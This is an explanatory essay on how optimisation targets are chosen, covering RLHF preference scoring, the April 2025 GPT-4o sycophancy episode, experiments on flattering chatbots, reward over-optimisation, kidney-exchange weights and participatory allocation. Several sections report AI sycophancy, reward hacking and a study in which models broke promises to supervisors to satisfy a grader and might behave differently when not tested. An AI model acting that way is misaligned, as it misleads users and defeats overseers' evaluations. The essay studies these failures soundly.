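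The timing of a rating also matters. A rater spends a few minutes on a comparison and never learns whether Rosa made up with her sister. Rosa could rate the answer herself, but if she did so straight away, she wouldn't know yet either.

Each answer gets a single score, even when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B. The scores that best fit these choices differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before this training, the objective above is highest when the odds of it giving A rather than B are (0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

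| Weight of the penalty (β) | How often Rosa gets answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, a preference that 30% of raters hold has almost no effect on what the chatbot does. This is good if those raters clicked carelessly, because the training has removed noise. But the data would be the same if they sincerely thought that people in Rosa's position need to hear the other side, and then the training would have overridden their judgement. The formula also doesn't account for how much each rater cares, so a mild preference among 70 people outweighs a strong one among 30.

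### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data.

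The updated model was flattering people and also, in OpenAI's words, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Researchers call this tendency to agree with users or flatter them sycophancy. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

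A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores Rosa's candid answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher weighted total as long as the thumbs signal has less than a third of the weight. At 30%, the candid answer leads by 0.57 to 0.55, and at 40%, the flattering one leads by 0.60 to 0.56.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model mostly gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its tests before release measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to release it despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users.

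By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

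These accounts come from OpenAI, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish separate tests of each change, so we can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. But the proxy had failed by OpenAI's own standards, because its measures of user approval rewarded sycophancy, which the company's published rules for its models already discouraged.

### What flattery does to people

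The best-known experiments on flattering chatbots appeared in *Science* in March 2026. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 11 leading models for advice and found that they endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

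In one of the experiments, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

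In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so a person who became more confident was not necessarily mistaken. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and followed people for longer. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no different.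 The effect was small, but it appeared in ordinary users and did not depend on how strong their friendships were.

Flattery can also leave factual mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners used a chatbot to solve technical problems, and the less flattering version corrected more of their wrong beliefs. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused this, while people enjoyed the chatbots because they felt validated. A developer might therefore be able to keep some of the validation while presenting facts from both sides.

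The most important evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering on average 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who started with opposite leanings, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

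The results are compatible because the studies compare flattery with different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compare a flattering adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compare a flattering adviser with a critical one. Even a biased adviser may mention something useful that the person had missed. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more flattering, it brought people together less but still didn't drive them apart. Flattery therefore seems to make advice worse, but not always worse than no advice. Investing money also differs from a quarrel with a sister, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and the user badly wants to be right.

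### Do people always prefer more flattery?

Recent experiments suggest a limit to how much flattery people approve of, and so to how far training on approval would push chatbots towards it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different standing instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and the "hard-sycophantic" version had to agree even if that made it less accurate. The baseline version had no extra instructions.

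| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 200 people then discussed political questions with one of these versions or a more mildly flattering one, and another 198 used one for feedback on e-mails. Users found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the flattering versions no higher than the baseline. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, users found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also compared the ordinary chatbot with 102 models on the market and found it about as sycophantic as the average. Sycophancy showed no upward trend over time.

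Approval therefore seems to rise with flattery up to about the level of current chatbots, then level off or fall. This eases the worry that companies will compete to make chatbots ever more flattering. But it also suggests that chatbots already flatter users about as much as users like, and that a company that made its chatbot more candid would probably lose some approval.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

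GPT-4o did well on measures of approval while its answers got worse by OpenAI's own standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) had already examined this pattern under controlled conditions. Because people's judgements are expensive to collect, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model to represent true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained chatbots to raise the smaller models' scores. As training continued, these proxy scores climbed, but the gold score rose and then fell, a decline researchers call over-optimisation.

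For chatbots trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a simple curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also states:

gain in true quality = d × (a − b ln d)

The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence and measures how far training has moved the chatbot. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. True quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. The table uses a = 2 and b = 1.

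| Distance from the original chatbot (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.61 |
| 2.7 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 1.25 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.64 |

In the tutoring example, more selection always helped the school, though less than the scores predicted, whereas here further optimisation does harm. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in true quality at a given distance, so stopping the training early would have worked just as well. However, their gold standard was itself a model, so the curve shows how two models' scores diverge, and real people's judgements might differ from both.

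The 2024 study also found over-optimisation in some newer methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Weaker chatbots relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of data. Performance grows roughly with the square root of log(M) or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K is large enough, only more comparisons help, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 would improve performance by only about 12%. A company can postpone over-optimisation by paying for more ratings, but each further improvement costs much more than the last. More ratings of the same kind also won't remove a preference for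 flattery that the raters share.

The size of the reward model's errors also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, where enormous mistakes are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are less rare. Suppose the original chatbot had a one in a billion chance of writing some meaningless phrase, and the reward model mistakenly gives that phrase a million points. A chatbot that uses the phrase in one conversation in 1,000, and otherwise answers as before, raises its average score by 1,000 points. Its KL from the original chatbot is only about 0.013, so the penalty hardly affects it. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a chatbot can reach an arbitrarily high score without being any more useful than before training.

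Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the best chatbot as useful as one likes. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. This is reassuring about one kind of failure, but quality can still decline in the way Gao and colleagues observed if the reward model makes systematic mistakes about answers unlike those the raters saw. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future sources of reward could have heavy tails.

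### What happens to qualities that the score leaves out

A reward model can also miss something users care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with a theorem about a system whose target covers only some of the attributes a person values. Suppose a chatbot's developers can divide ten units of effort between pleasantness, p, and accuracy, a. The value to the user is ln p + ln a, but the target includes only pleasantness.

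| Pleasantness | Accuracy | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Training a chatbot on human approval benefits the user at first, because the chatbot was less pleasant than it should have been. After that, each gain in pleasantness helps the user less than the loss of accuracy harms them, and the chatbot's value to the user falls without limit as accuracy approaches zero.

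The theorem makes the strong assumptions that people value every attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that the system goes on optimising indefinitely. An unlimited loss also requires that nothing can compensate for the missing attribute. If the value were √p + √a instead, the user would end up with 3.16 rather than the best possible 4.47, which is a loss but not a catastrophic one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by including every attribute in the target or by updating the target as they go. OpenAI did something like the latter when it withdrew its update, but by then the update was already available to millions of people.

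The philosopher Sven Neth objected in 2026 that the theorem considers only targets that leave attributes out completely, whereas a target could include all of them in a simplified form. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this objection and shows that such targets can also fail badly. In one example, a program controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It assigns three of the settings the same value that people do, but assigns the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so a program that always picks the setting with the highest value will cause the crash.

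This proves that a nearly correct target can be disastrous, but not that training often produces such a target. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation pressure, for example by having a system choose at random from the best 10% of its options instead of taking the best one. This would help little with only four settings. But if a chatbot choosing this way had a million possible answers and the reward model badly overrated one of them, it would give that answer only once in 100,000 times. It would also seldom give the best answer.

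### Learning to please the grader

Maier and colleagues point out that training can also miss its objective, so a chatbot may end up pursuing something other than what its developers specified, which here is a high score from the reward model. For example, a model might learn to work out what its grader (whatever program scores its answers) will reward. It would then behave exactly like a helpful model as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

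In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

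| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Across 14 programming tests, the later versions also followed the grader's preferences on style more often, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others.

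These were unreleased versions from a training run focused on ability, so the result does not show that chatbots trained on people's ratings do the same. It still complicates the remedies, because a model that has learned to please graders may do well on a test for flattery and still flatter people when it detects no test.

### A better measure or a different goal?

OpenAI's first proposal was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tired of flattery over time. In the three-week experiment, however, people with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and they continued to find it more helpful than people with the neutral chatbot found theirs. Three weeks is short, and someone who loses a friend because of bad advice may change their mind after a year. But present evidence makes it doubtful that measuring approval for longer would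 get rid of flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, mainly because people felt that it understood them best. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. If Rosa still prefers answer A after trying both, even a perfect measure of her approval will favour A, so anyone who thinks B is better for her wants a goal other than her approval.

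One possible aim is Rosa's long-term interest. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers look beyond short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes. A company could ask users a month later whether they had repaired the relationship. But a chatbot that aimed at reconciliation might send people back to relatives who mistreat them. The company would also need to know what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently. And it would need some account of a good life, because a hedonist might care about Rosa's peace of mind while an objective list theorist might care about her bond with her sister.

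Developers can also train chatbots on written principles. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a list of principles and its judgements replace some of the human ratings. Users can read and dispute these principles, which they can't do with a reward model. But principles work only if they affect the training. In April 2025 OpenAI's model became sycophantic even though the company's rules discouraged it. Somebody also has to interpret the principles. "Be honest" doesn't settle how bluntly a chatbot should tell Rosa about her sister's feelings. If a model applies the principle, its judgements are another proxy that training can over-optimise.

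Approval would still be useful under either goal. Rosa knows better than anyone whether an answer dealt with her question, and a thumbs-down often means something went wrong. A company could use her rating to judge whether an answer was clear and relevant, and use other evidence to judge whether it was true. It would then have to choose openly how much weight to give each, as Shi and Knox suggest for simpler tasks.

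### The charge of paternalism

A company such as OpenAI that gives Rosa answer B although she prefers A could be accused of paternalism, for putting its view of what is good for her above her own. She is an adult, and she may have wanted comfort from a chatbot because she gets enough criticism from her family. Cheng and colleagues used the opinions of Reddit users as a standard and accept that these may reflect the norms of a particular population. Other cultures may see family duties differently. The harm is also uncertain, since Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their versions in how often participants changed their opinions or how well they wrote.

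One reply is that many people say they want candour. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people wanted emotional support much more from friends and family than from a chatbot. This is again the conflict between the impulsive and the considered self, and a candid chatbot serves the considered one. But people may say they want the truth because it sounds better, so their choices deserve some weight too.

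A stronger reply is that users often don't know they are being flattered. Participants in the *Science* experiments frequently described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". If Rosa mistakes an echo of her own opinion for an impartial one, her approval doesn't show that she accepts being flattered. Correcting that mistake respects her choice more than exploiting it does. The answer also affects her sister, who doesn't get to rate it.

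These replies justify candour most clearly when someone asks a question and expects an impartial answer. They do much less to justify lecturing someone who has asked only for sympathy. OpenAI's solution is to let users choose among several personalities, which would answer part of the objection. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that choice is enough, because most people in their experiment chose the flattering version. A company could let users choose the tone but keep the facts the same for everyone, so that Rosa could ask for a gentler answer and still hear about her sister. Even this might reduce approval somewhat, because Naveed and Fain told their objective version to be respectful and people still found it less respectful than the others.

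## Who sets the target: data scientists, patients, donors and the public

Outsiders can seldom watch anyone choose a target. They learned how much OpenAI relied on thumbs-up ratings only because the company explained what had gone wrong. Passi and Barocas could watch the process directly because one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017.

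### What makes a good lead?

The company owned a business that the researchers call CarCorp. It collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

Some staff judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance, so they planned to predict which dealer would lend to each person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only a tenth of its leads and only as ranges such as 476–525. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely, so the team chose a score above 500 as its target.

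Each substitution was reasonable, but together they changed who stood to gain. Under the first plan, a person with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who lent to such people. Under the second, CarCorp might never pass on that person's details. But predicting dealers' decisions would have repeated any prejudice in them, while a simple cut-off might have introduced dealers to customers they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which plan was fairer. The team never explicitly debated that question. It discussed missing data, the price of buying more, and accuracy, which was little better than chance for people with scores around 500. The company then halted the project.

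### Making do with the records

Other teams also start from the data they have, as CarCorp's did. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. They typically adjusted a target until it was good enough on five criteria: validity, predictability, simplicity, usability in other places, and how little staff time and data it needed. The table gives an example of each kind of adjustment.

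| Adjustment | Example |
|---|---|
| Borrowing a target | Predicting whether applicants would average above 3.0 at university, because other admissions teams did |
| Combining outcomes | Measuring "work ethic" by comparing pupils' grades with the grades their test scores would predict |
| Swapping outcomes | Predicting kidney instead of heart complications of diabetes, because the heart ones were hard to predict |
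| Using a cheap substitute | Judging reading ability from an early online lesson, after checking it against the few test scores available |
| Refining a definition | Revising the rules for labelling animal diseases 20 to 30 times with vets |

The work-ethic measure shows how a value judgement can enter through a calculation. A pupil with high test scores and mediocre grades counts as lazy, even if she spends her evenings looking after a sick parent. The measure's designer had some evidence for it: pupils with low work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework, and the measure's predictions matched who stayed on and graduated.

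Guerdan and colleagues found that people were flexible about validity but often strict about accuracy. One data scientist would not continue with a project if the AUC was below 0.7, whereas validity has no comparable number. The kidney model's inputs were closely related to the team's definition of kidney disease, so its accuracy may have meant little. The data scientist on that project accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method.

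Others took validity more seriously. One abandoned an accurate model for coeliac disease after realising that it had been trained only on patients doctors already suspected were ill, although the clinic wanted to use it on everyone. Sometimes designers also have good reason to choose a target that is easy to measure. The designer of the reading measure could have asked for more tests, but thought that they would take too much time from lessons.

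### When software makes it quick to try targets

New tools can train a model on a candidate target within moments, so a team can compare dozens of targets. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how this affects people's choices. They asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to choose a target for finding students whose academic work or mental health had suffered in the pandemic. The 55 options were made from ten survey answers, used singly or in pairs.

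The software came in four versions. The first recommended the options closest in meaning to the goal, the second recommended those that a model predicted most accurately, and the third recommended those that did well on both counts. The fourth made no recommendations and let people experiment. Each participant used two versions.

People who experimented freely, or who saw recommendations based on prediction, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Those who experimented freely tended to start with relevant targets and move towards predictable ones as they saw results. Users of every version rated their final choice as moderately relevant on average, so those who made this shift didn't seem to notice it. The researchers call this "performance bias" and suggest that people pursue the number they can see.

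The design partly guarantees the result, because the researchers judged participants' choices by the same relevance score that some participants saw. But the pattern was the same when the researchers calculated relevance from the participants' own comparisons. Experts might be less influenced by the score than the students were.

### Asking the public who should get a kidney

In all these projects, specialists chose a target for other people. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried letting the public set the weights instead.

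Suppose Uma's brother wants to give her a kidney but has the wrong blood group. In a kidney exchange, he gives it to a stranger whose own willing donor gives one to Uma. Suppose two strangers, Victor and Wendy, could each complete this swap. Only one can have the brother's kidney, and either choice produces the same number of transplants, so maximising that number does not determine who gets it. Many exchanges add weights that favour some patients, and a committee usually sets these weights.

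Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online which characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys should or should not consider. Age had the most support, with 80 people for considering it and 10 against. Next came behaviour that affects health, such as drinking (53 and 5), and general health (44 and 9). Another 289 people then each compared eight imaginary patients who differed in these three respects, choosing one patient from each of the 28 pairs. The researchers converted the choices into weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to produce the scores in a chatbot's reward model.

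| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other illness | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
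| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The predicted chance that someone prefers one patient to another is the first patient's weight divided by the sum of both patients' weights. For the second and third patients in the table, it is 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%. Like chatbot ratings, the weights do not measure how strongly people feel, so a weight of 1 against 0.236 does not mean that the public considers the first life four times as valuable.

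Partly for this reason, the program uses the weights only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total weight among those that reach this number. Two patients with low weights always come before one with a high weight, because the survey didn't cover such trade-offs.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The program found a match for about 62% of the pairs with or without the weights. All eight types of patient had roughly this chance without the weights, but with them, patients at the top of the table were almost twice as likely to get a match as those at the bottom. Nearly all of the change affected hard-to-match pairs, where the patient has blood group O or the donor has AB. The sizes of the weights hardly mattered, since the results were almost identical when the researchers replaced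 the weights with numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order.

Freedman and colleagues wanted to show that the method works, and do not recommend these weights for real patients. They say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons and give them expert advice, for instance on the outlook after skin cancer.

### Letting people's models vote

A food charity in Pittsburgh went further and involved people with a stake in the outcome. 412 Food Rescue sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. They often did what was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers might have to drive further.

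For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with a charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. Their method has four steps.

1. Each participant chooses between pairs of possible deliveries, which differ in distance, local poverty, time since the last donation and so on. A program learns a model of the person's priorities.
2. Participants can also write a rule themselves by giving points to each factor, and then keep whichever model represents them better.
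3. When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the organisations. With m organisations, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place nothing. This is the Borda rule.
4. A dispatcher sees the organisations with the most points, and how each group of participants ranked them on average.

When tested on records of past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making journeys longer. Participants considered it fair, and building the models revealed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. A test on old records can't show whether volunteers would accept the new journeys, and people who helped build a system may trust it more than others would.

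### Would people give the same answer tomorrow?

Both projects assume that a person's choices reveal a fairly settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by showing people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the order changed. People departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time in controversial cases, but almost never in cases where nearly everyone agreed. Few of these changes seem to have been input errors, since participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to alter fewer than 2% of them.

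Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people and more complicated cases, and found that people changed their answers 6–20% of the time. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person tended to agree slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable than for the 147 most stable people.

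Random changes in people's answers do little harm to the results of a large survey. Suppose that 300 people split 63% to 37% over a case, and each gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time. The recorded split will be about 59% to 41%, typically varying by about two points between surveys, so the majority's choice should stay the same. This kind of instability is a weak objection to the kidney weights, because only their order mattered. It is a stronger objection to the food charity's method, where each model represents one person and only 15 of the 23 participants completed every session.

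Averaging doesn't help if many people change in the same direction. About half of Keswani's participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may just have been tired, which would favour the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers should also ask for reasons. The food charity's participants could do something similar by moving between comparisons and written rules until they were satisfied. But Lee and colleagues warn that the way a model is built may influence the beliefs it is supposed to record.

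The form of the question also matters. Only nine of the 100 people in the first kidney survey named a criminal record as a consideration, so Freedman and colleagues left it out. They suspect that many more would have agreed to it if asked directly. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to name it. Keswani and colleagues did include violent crimes in their cases. A patient's criminal record could therefore count for nothing or for a good deal, depending on how the researchers chose what to include.

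Defenders of surveys can reply that committees are probably no more consistent, but nobody tests them by asking the same question ten times. The inconsistencies among the charity's staff support this reply. Changing one's answer in a close case is also not a failing.

### Should a majority's view of drinkers count?

Even stable answers might be a bad guide. The public ranked a 30-year-old who drank heavily below one who had had cancer, and the survey doesn't show why. Some people may have thought that drinkers do worse after a transplant, a factual belief that a doctor could correct. Others may have thought that drinkers deserve a kidney less, and better information would not change that. The preference for younger patients is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect the years a transplant would add, a belief in fair innings or a low opinion of the old.

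*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to basing the target on people's preferences at all, because the fact that people prefer something does not show that acting on it is right. If a culture valued the lives of a minority less, an accurate survey would reproduce that prejudice. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this danger and respond by giving the program only the characteristics that most people consider relevant. Most people in their first survey did not accept race as a reason to favour anyone, so they left it out of the second. This is useful against prejudices that people disown but gives little protection against those they are comfortable with, because the same public decides which characteristics are acceptable.

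Freedman and colleagues also point out that a programmer who builds in one moral theory has to choose among theories that philosophers still dispute, and that a committee's weights are often opaque. A public survey at least leaves a record that a patient can read and challenge. That is a good reason to prefer a survey to an unexplained committee decision, but the record would not help a 70-year-old with blood group O. A hospital could let the public help decide close cases and still refuse to rank patients by their past drinking.

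### What the vote does to a minority

When people disagree, the method of combining their answers also affects whose views prevail. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car should save. It learned a set of weights for each voter, which can be combined by averaging. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studied what averaging does when a population consists of two groups with different views.

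Suppose that 70% of people care only about a patient's age and 30% only about drinking. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 to age and 0.3 to drinking. When the groups disagree about two patients, the minority gets its way only if the difference in drinking is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the difference in age. If both differences follow the same bell curve, this happens in about 26% of disputes, less than the minority's 30% share. Feffer and colleagues show that the shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart. People can also exaggerate, and if each group reports whatever weights serve it best, either the reports never stabilise or the majority wins every dispute.

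If everyone is honest, averaging is still better for this minority than a simple majority vote on each case, which would give it nothing.

The Borda rule favours compromises, but its choice between two options can depend on whether a third, losing option is available. Suppose three models rank a distant pantry first, a nearby shelter second and an after-school club last, while two models rank the shelter first, the club second and the pantry last. Each option gets one point from a model for every option ranked below it. The shelter gets 7 points, the pantry 6 and the club 2, so the shelter gets the food. If the club is closed that day, the pantry beats the shelter by 3 points to 2, even though every model still ranks those two in the same order.

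Neither outcome is a mistake, because three participants wanted to help the pantry, two thought it the worst choice, and the rule has to favour one side. The food charity's system at least shows the dispatcher how each group ranked an organisation, so the dispatcher can see that volunteers disliked a delivery that everyone else favoured, which a single score would hide.

### Who gets a vote, and on what

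Staff of the recipient organisations represented the people who eat the food, who had no vote themselves. Lee and colleagues explain that they did not have these people's contact details, and that most would have known little about how deliveries work. All but one of the participants were white because the researchers relied on volunteers; they planned to recruit from minorities next. The UK's liver service consulted patients when it reviewed its scheme, but the kidney survey gave patients and donors no special role, and CarCorp's borrowers had no say.

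There are also arguments against leaving everything to the people most affected. A recipient organisation has an interest in ranking its own needs highly, and the charity's staff may understand the whole operation better. But somebody then has to decide how much each group's vote counts. With one vote each, the eight recipient organisations that joined at the start would have outvoted the three staff members.

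*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* objects more broadly that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice, and uses the assignment of pupils to schools as its example. A parent who ranks five poor schools cannot use the ranking to ask for a better one. Similarly, the kidney survey asked which of two patients should miss out, so respondents could not use it to ask for more donors. The paper considers preferences a useful signal but argues that people should also have other ways to take part. The charity could, for example, hold a meeting about whether to pay drivers for long journeys, which might reduce the conflict between volunteers and distant pantries before any model had to vote on it.

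## Whether any target can be free of value judgements

Voting can settle whose values go into a target, but some people hope for a target that needs no values at all. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions without human bias. Philosophers have debated since at least the 1950s whether even scientists can keep values out of factual conclusions.

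### The cost of being wrong

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory that checks a drug for a lethal ingredient needs to be much surer of its result than a factory that checks belt buckles for defects.

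Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of vaccine and finds a probability p that it contains live virus. Throwing away a good batch is a false alarm, which costs c. Using a contaminated batch is a miss, which costs m. The expected cost is (1 − p)c if the laboratory discards the batch and pm if it releases it. Discarding is therefore better when

p > c / (c + m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 1 and m is 9, so the laboratory should discard any batch with more than a 10% chance of contamination. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The laboratory can use tests to help estimate p, but not to determine how many wasted batches are as bad as one infected child.

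Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists make value judgements well before they reach a final conclusion. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats three different doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. When a slide is doubtful, recording a tumour risks needlessly strict regulation, while not recording one risks leaving people exposed to a poison. An AI model trained on one group's readings would learn that group's way of handling doubtful cases.

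### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. If the chance of contamination is 2%, a doctor who tolerates at most 0.1% would throw the batch away, while a vet who tolerates up to 10% would use it. If the laboratory reported only that the batch was safe or unsafe, it would mislead one of them.

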